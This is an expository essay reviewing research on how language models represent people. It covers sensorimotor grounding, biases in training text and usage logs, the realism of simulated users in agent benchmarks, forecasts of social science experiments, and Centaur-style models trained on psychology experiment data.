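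Bodily experience is the best-studied gap. Writers seldom explain what it feels like to lift a suitcase, because readers have lifted one themselves. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this knowledge models pick up anyway in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated under the same instructions. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people with how well those people agreed with one another. They made one comparison for each model on each scale, and the table shows how many gave no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with one another.

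| What the ratings are about | Example of a scale | Model agreed as well as people did |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and emotion | How exciting or calming "flower" is | 16 of 28 |
| The senses | How much one experiences a flower by smell | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much one experiences it by moving the torso | 2 of 20 |

This test is lenient towards the models. A model that always gave the average person's rating would agree with individuals better than they agree with one another, because only one of the two sets of ratings being compared would contain an individual's quirks. The models' failures on smell, touch and movement are therefore more informative. All six successes in the last two rows were GPT-4's, and it had also trained on images.

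Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely tied to vision, and how closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, a similar pair with and without image training, the figure was 26%. But the models in each pair differed in other ways, and *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models trained on images were no better than others at rating how visual a word is. People born blind also form concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, so language alone can convey more about the senses than one might expect.

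Newer models have closed much of the gap when they answer direct questions. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as touch, sound, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76. The estimated ceiling, based on how well people agree with each other, was 0.89. Larger models did better.

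The same models did much worse when they had to say whatever came to mind. They listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and the researchers sorted the results into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal associations. The models produced more verbal associations and fewer emotional ones than people did. The best correlation with people was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.97, and larger models did no better. Translation may account for some of the gap, because the human lists came from a German study and the models saw the nouns in English. But a second experiment, based on a different human study, gave a similar correlation of 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91.

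Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of this knowledge but don't use it as people do. This seriously limits how well they can predict behaviour, since nobody prompts a model to consider how tired, cold or ashamed a person is at each moment. In the models' lists, words tend to lead to other words, as one would expect of a learner that has had only words to learn from.

Asking people directly can fill part of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of English words. They then checked whether words that people rated alike also got similar ratings from the model. On this measure, the model's similarity to people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on the English ratings also raised its similarity to Dutch speakers from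 0.13 to 0.64, not far below the 0.72 reached by training on Dutch ratings. Data about one population mostly carried over to the other because their bodies are much the same. Data about religion or politics would probably carry over less well.

However, the improvement depended on the form of the training data. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of on ratings, its ratings improved only slightly. It is therefore doubtful that the model learned about bodily experience in general. It may mostly have learned how people fill in this kind of questionnaire.

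### Does a skewed sample make a skewed picture?

The evidence so far suggests a simple argument:

1. The training text describes some people, and some parts of life, much more fully than others.
2. A language model learns about people from that text.
3. A picture drawn from a skewed record is skewed in the same way.
4. Therefore the model's picture of people is skewed.

The first premise is well supported. The second leaves out post-training, which can make an AI system's model of people more or less accurate. Wu and colleagues used it to correct a gap in the text, but Santurkar and colleagues found that the models trained on human ratings leaned towards a narrow set of opinions.

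The third premise is the most doubtful, because a language model infers who is probably writing and continues accordingly, as in the letter to the landlord. The premise would hold if the model averaged all its text, as a pollster averages answers. But a model learns how surgeons write from text by surgeons, and adding a billion pages by teenagers need not make its imitation of surgeons sound younger. If that is right, a group's share of the corpus matters little as long as the group appears often enough. The classifier marked 0.12% of the documents in Dolma, another public corpus, as African American Language, but that comes to 3.1 million documents. The system that predicted people's values from eight questions used data from fewer than 4,000 people to learn how those values vary.

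This reply defeats the argument as it stands, because a model can form an accurate picture of a minority even if text about that minority is a tiny part of the corpus. But that works only if the text by or about a group represents the group fairly, and Deas and colleagues' readers found that much of what looked like African American Language wasn't. A model that learned from 3.1 million documents of that quality could form a detailed picture of song lyrics and advertising rather than of the people who speak African American Language.

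Selection also operates inside every group, so telling the model that a person is over eighty doesn't correct for which people over eighty wrote the text. Suppose there are a million people over eighty, and 10,000 of them write online. Half of the million leave the house most days, and they are three times as likely to write as the rest. Then 7,500 of the 10,000 writers go out most days, so an estimate from the text would be 75% when the true figure is 50%. Meng's formula applies within this group just as it does to a whole electorate. Although the correlation between going out and writing is only 0.05, the 10,000 writers give an estimate about as accurate as one from four people over eighty picked at random.

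A defender of the reply can say that the model should then use finer distinctions. If 2,500 housebound people write, it can learn what they are like and use that knowledge when a prompt mentions being housebound. Garzón and colleagues' results partly support this. In a further test, they rebuilt an American study of retirement saving with simulated respondents. Given only demographic facts, the model reproduced the separate links between saving and three factors: tolerance of risk, attention to the future and financial knowledge. It reproduced how the three combine only when it had each person's fuller survey record, and even then it got the size or direction of some effects wrong.

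Dividing people into finer categories can't help when nobody in the relevant category writes, or when the trait that determines who writes never shows in the text. It also doesn't show how common each category is. A model might describe a housebound woman of eighty-five very well and still misjudge how many women of eighty-five are housebound. It could get that number from a census report or another careful survey on the web and use it to correct for who writes, but many questions about ordinary life have never been surveyed.

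The argument is strongest when the prompt doesn't specify which people it is about. The model then has to use some default person, and both the corpus and post-training influence who that is. The models that listed too few feelings for "justice" could rate emotion quite accurately when asked to. In the same way, a model may be able to describe life in rural Bolivia and still describe a wedding with American guests when a user asks how people usually celebrate one.

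## What conversations and developer traffic show of people

Records of what people ask chatbots could fill some of the gaps in published text, but they have their own selection bias, which depends on the channel the requests come through and on what people think a machine is for.

### A system that has met people only through an API

A system that learned about people only from the requests developers' programs send it through an API could form a false picture of them. On a typical day it would get thousands of functions to debug, invoices to sort and sales emails to draft, and it might conclude that people mainly want code. It might infer that people never tire because requests keep coming at four in the morning, and that they have no families because nobody who sends an invoice mentions their children. Since each request arrives without any link to earlier ones, people might also seem to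 have no past and never to change their minds.

The first two mistakes come from treating every request as a person. A shop's program that forwards 5,000 complaints overnight is carrying out a decision that one engineer made months ago. Or suppose ten people in a hundred are programmers whose tools each send 200 requests a day, while the other ninety each ask one question a day about something else. Then 2,000 of the 2,090 daily requests, or 96%, concern code, although only 10% of the people write any.

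Inferring from an invoice that its sender has no children is a logical mistake, because an invoice would leave them out either way. But the system could avoid this mistake only if it had information about what people usually leave out of invoices, and it has no other data about people.

The system could still get a good deal right, such as which errors programmers make and which jobs companies want to automate. The material in the requests also describes many people who did not send them. In a sample of API traffic from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found programs that drafted replies to business emails and scheduled appointments. If a customer writes to complain that a birthday present came too late for her son, her email shows that she has a family and can lose her temper. The system might therefore learn more about people from the material it processes than from the requests themselves.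 It could even learn that weekends differ from weekdays, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of personal requests rises at weekends in API traffic too, though from a low level.

### How the channels differ

A company that looked at only one of its channels would get a distorted picture of its users. Anthropic regularly samples traffic from its API and from its chatbot's website, Claude.ai, and has Claude classify it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of the API involved automation, where the user hands over a task and gives little further input, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Coding and related tasks made up 44% of API traffic and 36% of conversations on the website. Anthropic's next sample, from November 2025, showed similar differences.

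| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Task handed over with minimal back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Coding and related tasks | 34% | 46% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Task judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Some of these differences come from the records rather than from the people. Anthropic could analyse API traffic only as separate request-answer pairs. When someone corrects Claude three times on the website, the record shows one person working towards a result, but the same exchange through the API would look like four unrelated requests, three of them with poor answers.

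The 77% is also out of date. Anthropic (2026) found that automation in API traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026. Coding was also moving from the website to the API, largely because of Claude Code, a programming tool that splits one piece of work into many API calls. As in the example of the ten programmers, the share of coding requests can therefore grow even if the share of people who code does not. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in the same three months, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

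*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) cites a worldwide figure of 27% for work-related ChatGPT use, but found only 18.5% in its own sample from India, which was younger and contained more students. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), OpenAI's data shows that the share of work messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, and OpenAI reported that the balance continued in line with past trends in early 2026. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, so some of the decline could come from people moving their work to an employer's account.

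An AI system that learned about people only from Claude.ai conversations would estimate that work accounts for nearly half of what they want help with, while one that learned only from ChatGPT conversations would estimate about a quarter. Either figure can change within months as new people sign up. OpenAI reported in 2026 that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 grew by more than ten percentage points in a year.

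Less is known about who the users are. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users in spring 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey left out infrequent users, and some people may be more willing to answer than others, so the figures for all users could be less extreme.

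Even a perfect sample of users would show only what people bring to an AI system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 sessions linked to research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists in a survey ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A system that learned only from the logs would overestimate the role of data analysis in science, because it is the work that people delegate most readily.

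The channel also changes how people behave in the same task. Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code, although the requests were similar. Writers therefore appear to revise repeatedly in the chat records, but to know what they want and accept what they get in the Claude Code records.

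### Which interactions reach the model

A conversation can shape a model directly only if the company trains on it, and companies treat consumer chats and developer traffic differently. Under the terms Anthropic introduced in 2025, people with consumer accounts choose whether the company may train on their chats. OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user switches this off. Neither company's 2025 terms allowed it to train on business customers' API traffic by default, a rule OpenAI had adopted in March 2023. Developer traffic, which gives the more distorted picture of people, was therefore less likely to reach the training data. Letting consumers choose also introduces some selection, since people who discuss an illness or a divorce may be more likely to refuse.

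Users also shape models when they click a button to rate an answer. On Claude.ai, this feedback gives Anthropic's researchers permission to read the conversation, according to Anthropic's description of how it checked its classifications. Few people rate an answer that is just adequate, so the ratings probably over-represent answers that delighted or annoyed people.

The paid annotators who compare answers during post-training have a more systematic influence. Engineers train a second network to predict which of two answers the annotators will prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that this network scores highly. The assistant in effect learns what the annotators think a user would want, which may differ from what the user wants. The best-documented group is the one that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described in its 2022 paper. OpenAI found these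 roughly 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Any two of them agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of comparisons the preferred answer depended on who rated it. InstructGPT is now many generations old, and today's annotators may differ a lot from this group.

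Developers increasingly train and test AI assistants with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but their behavior comes entirely from a model's picture of people, so a test is only as good as that picture. Two studies from 2026 measured how accurate the picture is.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

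τ-bench measures how well AI agents do customer service for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives a simulated customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to talk to the customer and make the right changes in a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had both people and language models play the customers in 165 of these tasks. They used 451 people, with three per task, and 31 models. The human and AI customers all dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the customers.

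Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six measures and averaged the scores. Four of the measures concern behaviour: style of communication, how much information a customer gives at once, how customers express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these combines several habits, and the score for a habit is

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

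where *M* is how often the model shows the habit and *H* is how often people do. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, against 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth measure compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the gap between the two success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps. If the agent did ten percentage points better with the simulator at every level, the simulator would score 90. The last measure compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

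The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the best average, and for GPT-5.1. The "people" column shows how closely groups of human participants matched one another, which is a realistic ceiling for the simulators.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
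| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

The simulators differed most from people in style. They were wordy and uniformly polite, and tended to give a name, email address and order number at the start, where a person might give only a first name and wait for a question. People sometimes got angry and told the agent that a fee was ridiculous. Simulators more often dropped the point and tried something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear.

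All this made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect its agent to fail about 22 customers in a hundred, when it would really fail about 36. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent more favourably than people did. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range, although it slightly underrated how well the agent completed the tasks.

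More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Telling a model what it was getting wrong did not help either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its average score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better prompt may exist.

The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. The participants were paid workers from the platform Prolific, mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were playing a role, with nothing to lose if the agent got the booking wrong. Real customers would probably be less patient, in which case the simulators are even further from them than the scores show. The behavioural scores also compare only how common each habit is overall. This is close to what item-mean fidelity measures for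 survey answers, so a crowd of identical simulated customers could get full marks if their habits matched the human average.

### 24 simulated users and the spread of real ones

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated users show the variety of real ones, which an average misses. The study used 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they wrote. A language model summarised each user's goal. Each of 24 user simulators then pursued these goals in conversation with an assistant.

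Another language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, real or simulated. It covered matters such as how the user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and had a program sort them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. They could then compare the share of real users in each cluster, *P*, with the share of simulated users, *Q*. They used three measures:

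- Forward divergence, the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all clusters, is high when the simulator misses behaviour that is common among real users.
- Backward divergence, the sum of *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*), is high when the simulator invents behaviour that real users seldom show.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares *P* and *Q* each with their average and takes the mean of the two results, so it reflects both kinds of error.

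Suppose half of real users are terse and half are chatty, but only 10% of simulated users are terse. The forward divergence is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(5/9), or 0.51, and the backward divergence is 0.37. The forward figure is higher because the simulator produces few terse users, who make up half of all real users.

The next table gives Jensen–Shannon scores, where lower is better. For the first row, the researchers matched each conversation with one from another real user who had a similar goal.

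| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

These scores are more reliable for ranking the simulators than for measuring their distance from real users. Under the formulas above, the Jensen–Shannon figure can never exceed a quarter of the sum of the other two, but it does for every simulator in the paper, so at least some of the scores must have been rescaled. Real and simulated users still clearly differ, since a simple classifier that saw only the numerical versions of the descriptions could tell them apart between 91% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator, compared with 50% for guessing.

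Mehri and colleagues also looked at which behaviours accounted for the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. It failed to reproduce users who wrote tersely and gave orders, and it produced enthusiastic thanks, greetings and farewells that real users didn't offer. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in a different setting with a different method, so neither result is likely to be an accident of measurement.

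The two studies reached different results for models trained specifically to imitate users. HumanLM-opinion was among the best on coding here but came far behind the general-purpose models on τ-bench, where it averaged 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think such models struggle to follow the instructions for a complicated role. UserLM-8b's good result on writing is suspect because its training data came from WildChat and overlaps with the test. A simulator that resembles people in one kind of conversation may not resemble them in another.

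Post-training may be part of the problem. In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote more like real users than the version trained to be an assistant. That makes sense if post-training brings out one helpful character, since a patient and grateful assistant would be bad at imitating an impatient customer. But a result from a single small model is weak evidence.

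WildChat's users are not a representative sample of chatbot users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide. Australians may ask for less guidance, or the difference could come from who volunteers to share their chats. A simulator that matched WildChat perfectly might therefore still differ from the public.

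### Testing a model against its own picture of people

If a developer trains and tests an agent with the same simulated customers, the agent's score can rise while it gets no better with people. For example, if those customers always give their order number at once, the agent never has to learn to ask for it, and testing won't show whether it can. Adding a second simulator gives only limited protection, because agreement between simulators may only mean that they share a mistake. Mehri and colleagues compared their 24 simulators with one another on both tasks. In 30% of the comparisons, the Jensen–Shannon score was below 0.10, meaning the two simulators were much closer to each other than any simulator was to real users. The study's measurements also relied on a language model's descriptions of how people behave, although 15 human judges who checked a sample of the clusters mostly agreed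 with the grouping.

The loop can also extend from one model to the next. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic said in a 2026 filing that it increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations. Engineers can check the data against human behaviour, so this does not show that Claude's successors inherit its errors about people. But an error that nobody checks for could persist through several generations of models.

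Real conversations avoid this problem, but people speak differently to machines than to each other. Someone who types "still broken, fix it" to a chatbot would probably be more tactful with a colleague. Anthropic notes that prompts are often terse and informal. A model that treated them as typical of human speech would overestimate how rude people are, while the simulators underestimate it.

People also adapt to AI systems. Anthropic found in its February data that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was three to four points after controlling for differences in tasks and other factors. Part of the gap may arise because people who had poor results stopped using Claude. If the rest is learning, the logs of experienced users partly record habits they learned from using Claude.

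Conversations are still worth learning from because they record everyday needs that people seldom write about. Published text over-represents what its writers found worth telling, as when travellers post about late trains. Few people would write an essay about wondering what to cook, but in Anthropic's data requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Questions about sleep peaked around 5 a.m., and tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical advice. A learner with these records could reconstruct quite a lot of ordinary life, including the tiredness that did not show in the imaginary API traffic.

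Conversations also contain corrections, which books almost never do. A published letter of condolence shows only the version its writer sent. In a chat, the same person may reject one draft as too formal and another because it mentions God, which reveals what they wanted from the letter. Finished letters would not show this as directly, however many a model learned from. Simulated users cannot supply this evidence, because they can object only to what a model already expects people to dislike.

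But many people who dislike an answer never say so. A user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up, and the log looks the same either way. Automatic checks are a poor substitute for asking users. When Zhou and colleagues surveyed their participants, they said that 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded.

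## Predicting people on average and in new experiments

Simulated users differ from real ones in obvious ways, but a model that imitates individuals badly may still predict average behaviour well. The best evidence for this comes from forecasts of experiments in which researchers change one thing about people's situation and measure how their average behaviour shifts.

### Forecasting 70 experiments

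In July 2026, *Nature* published a study by Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text, and ask everyone the same questions. The difference between two groups' average answers is the treatment effect, and the 70 experiments contained 469 such effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, putting their plans on record before they collected data, so the archive should contain few effects that someone found only by searching through the results.

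The team did not ask GPT-4 to forecast the effects directly. It described imaginary participants by age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 also got the experimental text, the question and the answer scale, and estimated how each participant would respond. The team then averaged the simulated answers within each group and subtracted:

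predicted effect = average simulated answer with the treatment − average simulated answer without it

Suppose an experiment tests whether a text about flood damage raises support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4's simulated participants average 58 with the text and 52 without it, so the predicted effect is 6 points. Real participants average 49 and 46, so the real effect is 3 points. GPT-4 overestimated support by 9 points in one group and 6 in the other, but most of that error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Forecasting effects is therefore less demanding than predicting average answers, because a model can be wrong about how much people support the tax as long as its errors are similar in both groups.

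The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different version of the archive and found a correlation of 0.85, which means the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variance in the effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. Bickley notes that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and GPT-4 made partly different mistakes.

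Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared AI and expert forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the previous generation.

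A correlation doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. GPT-4's predictions could therefore correlate well with the real effects even though they were about twice as large. If every prediction were exactly double the real effect, the errors would be as large as those of a forecaster who always predicted no effect. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, as taz points out, and halving the predictions would remove much of the error. But researchers can only find the right correction by comparing predictions with real results, and it may differ in other fields. Without a correction, a researcher who planned an experiment around a doubled effect would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of the effect.

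GPT-4's predictions had lower correlations with the results in a second archive, which contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments against one another on the same outcome, such as twenty messages encouraging people to get vaccinated. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that messages with the same purpose have similar effects, whereas effects from 70 unrelated experiments differ widely and are easier to rank. The same thing happened in the table of Maria, Tom and Aisha's answers, where predictions looked better across two questions than within either one. Campaign managers usually have to choose between similar messages, so the megastudies are the more relevant test for them.

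Models also seem to have trouble with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as the flood text persuading homeowners but not tenants. A main effect is the effect of one factor on people overall, such as the flood text raising support for the tax. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, and it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because published experiments usually found the effect the researchers expected, so a model that always predicted the expected effect would also reproduce most of them. Interactions are harder to guess, and they matter more to anyone who wants to know for whom a treatment works.

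### Matching the answers themselves

A model can accurately predict an experiment's effect even if its simulated answers don't resemble people's, because errors can cancel out when one condition's results are subtracted from another's. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, measures how faithfully models reproduce the human responses themselves. It combines 20 datasets, with participants from around the world and tasks ranging from moral decisions to economic choices. The best model scored 40.80 out of 100.

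Scores rose log-linearly with model size, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Giving a model more computing time to reason before it answered did not help. Scores also had a correlation of 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a reasoning test that requires a lot of factual knowledge. Much of that correlation could arise just because larger models do better on most tests, though knowing more about the world may also help a model simulate people.

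Accuracy also depended on how much people disagreed with one another. One can measure disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of people who give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. If 95% of people say yes and 5% say no, the entropy is 0.20. If they split evenly, it is 0.69, the maximum for two answers. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, improved simulations of low-entropy questions and worsened simulations of high-entropy ones. This makes sense because an assistant learns to settle on one good answer, which leaves out few people when nearly everyone agrees but half of them when they split evenly.

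The models were least accurate when simulating a specific demographic group. Bickley reports that accuracy in the *Nature* study was broadly good across groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. This is surprising, since Santurkar and colleagues had found that models trained on human ratings lean towards liberal opinions. Both results can be true because a model may misjudge how many Republicans support a carbon tax and still correctly predict how a text about floods changes their support.

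### Training on records of behaviour

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so one way to get better predictions is to train a model on what people did in experiments. In 2025, Binz and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to make Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes how the approach works and tests it on a smaller scale.

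Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, and games in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the best rewards. Binz and colleagues turned each participant's whole session into a text. In one experiment, the text begins with instructions to learn which shapes belong to category R and which to category C. It then gives the first shape (a small white triangle), the button the participant pressed, and the correct category, before moving on to the next shape.

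The model learns to predict each button press from everything before it. The penalty is the same −ln *p* as in pretraining, but it applies only to the participant's choices, so the model isn't trained to predict the instructions. The developers also left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small addition called an adapter. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers in the network, for example, an adapter of rank 8 adds the product of two thin grids, 8,192 by 8 and 8 by 8,192. This means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. An adapter of higher rank has more numbers to train and can learn more complex changes to the grid.

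Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, and it predicted their choices better than models psychologists had designed for each task. It also did well on tasks and subject areas missing from its training data.

Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data. Training reduced the average penalty of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, which corresponds to raising the probability it gave to people's actual choices from about 0.48 to about 0.59. With a larger adapter, it matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The eight models they compared most closely all ended up between 0.509 and 0.537, and adding more participants brought less and less improvement. These results suggest that the models were close to the limit of how well anyone can predict these choices, since people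 may choose differently when they see the same problem again.

But on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, a later collection, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better. All 14 trained models had beaten the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Training on behaviour therefore taught the small models a lot about the 160 familiar experiments and much less about people in general. Testing only on new participants in the familiar experiments would not have revealed this.

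SocSci210 is a broader collection, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. Its developers used it to train the Socrates models, the best of which has 14 billion parameters. On studies left out of its training data, this model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the model it started from and 13% better than GPT-4o. When the developers trained on some conditions of a study and tested on the others, the improvement was 71%. As with Centaur, predictions improve most when the training data contains something very similar to the test.

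### Does Centaur read the question?

Several researchers suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts to predict people's choices. In many experiments, people tend to repeat their choices. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in ten will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without information about what the buttons do. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) tested for such shortcuts by removing parts of Centaur's prompts. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the prompts left out the instructions or included only the participant's earlier choices.

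This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to use Centaur to predict new experiments. Suppose researchers reverse the rules of a game, so that players now win by avoiding the option that pays most. People who read the new instructions would change their behaviour from the first round. A model that doesn't use the instructions would keep predicting the old behaviour until the record included enough of the new choices, so researchers couldn't rely on it for a forecast before running the experiment.

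However, the critics tested only four experiments each, and Oh and Gobet reached a more favourable result with a larger set. They distinguish two versions of the objection. In the first, the model needs only the earlier choices. In the second, it also uses the layout of the text (a shape, then a button, then a result) but ignores the descriptions of the shapes and results. To test both, they kept the choices and layout but replaced the descriptions with generic placeholders. This eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance.

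They also shuffled the order of the rounds in two experiments. The models' accuracy stayed the same in the experiment where the rounds were independent, but changed in the one where each round depended on the participant's earlier responses. If the models used only the layout, shuffling should have had the same effect in both experiments.

These results make the strongest form of the objection unlikely for the experiments tested, but they do not fully answer it. A text full of placeholders looks unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on it for that reason alone. Both sides could also be right. A model may rely heavily on the shapes and little on the instructions, since within each experiment in Psych-101 the instructions hardly change while the shapes change every round. A direct test would give people and the model the same altered instructions and compare how much the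 behaviour of each changes.

Oh and Gobet see a model like Centaur as a way to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories still miss. If a psychologist's theory gives people's choices a probability of 0.52 in an experiment and the model gives them 0.59, the choices contain some regularity that the theory has not captured. Oh and Gobet do not consider such a model a theory of the mind, because it does not explain how people make choices.

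### How a good average hides a bad distribution

A shop deciding how much to stock needs to know more than what the average customer buys. Suppose four customers buy 1, 1, 5 and 5 packs of noodles, and a model predicts that each will buy 3. The predicted average is right, although nobody bought 3. The Wasserstein distance measures this error as the average amount by which the predicted purchases would have to change to match the real ones. Here two predictions have to fall by 2 packs and two have to rise by 2, so the distance is 2 packs.

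*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to previously unpublished data from a 2010 Korean experiment. For each of 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands of instant noodles, 52 people in their twenties stated whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten language models received the same people's profiles and answered the same questions. The researchers compared the models with simple rules based on the human data. One rule predicts the pooled distribution of all the human answers for every promotion. Another predicts that everyone will buy exactly the average number of packs for that promotion. The table shows the results for quantity.

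| | Error in the average (packs) | Distance between distributions (packs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
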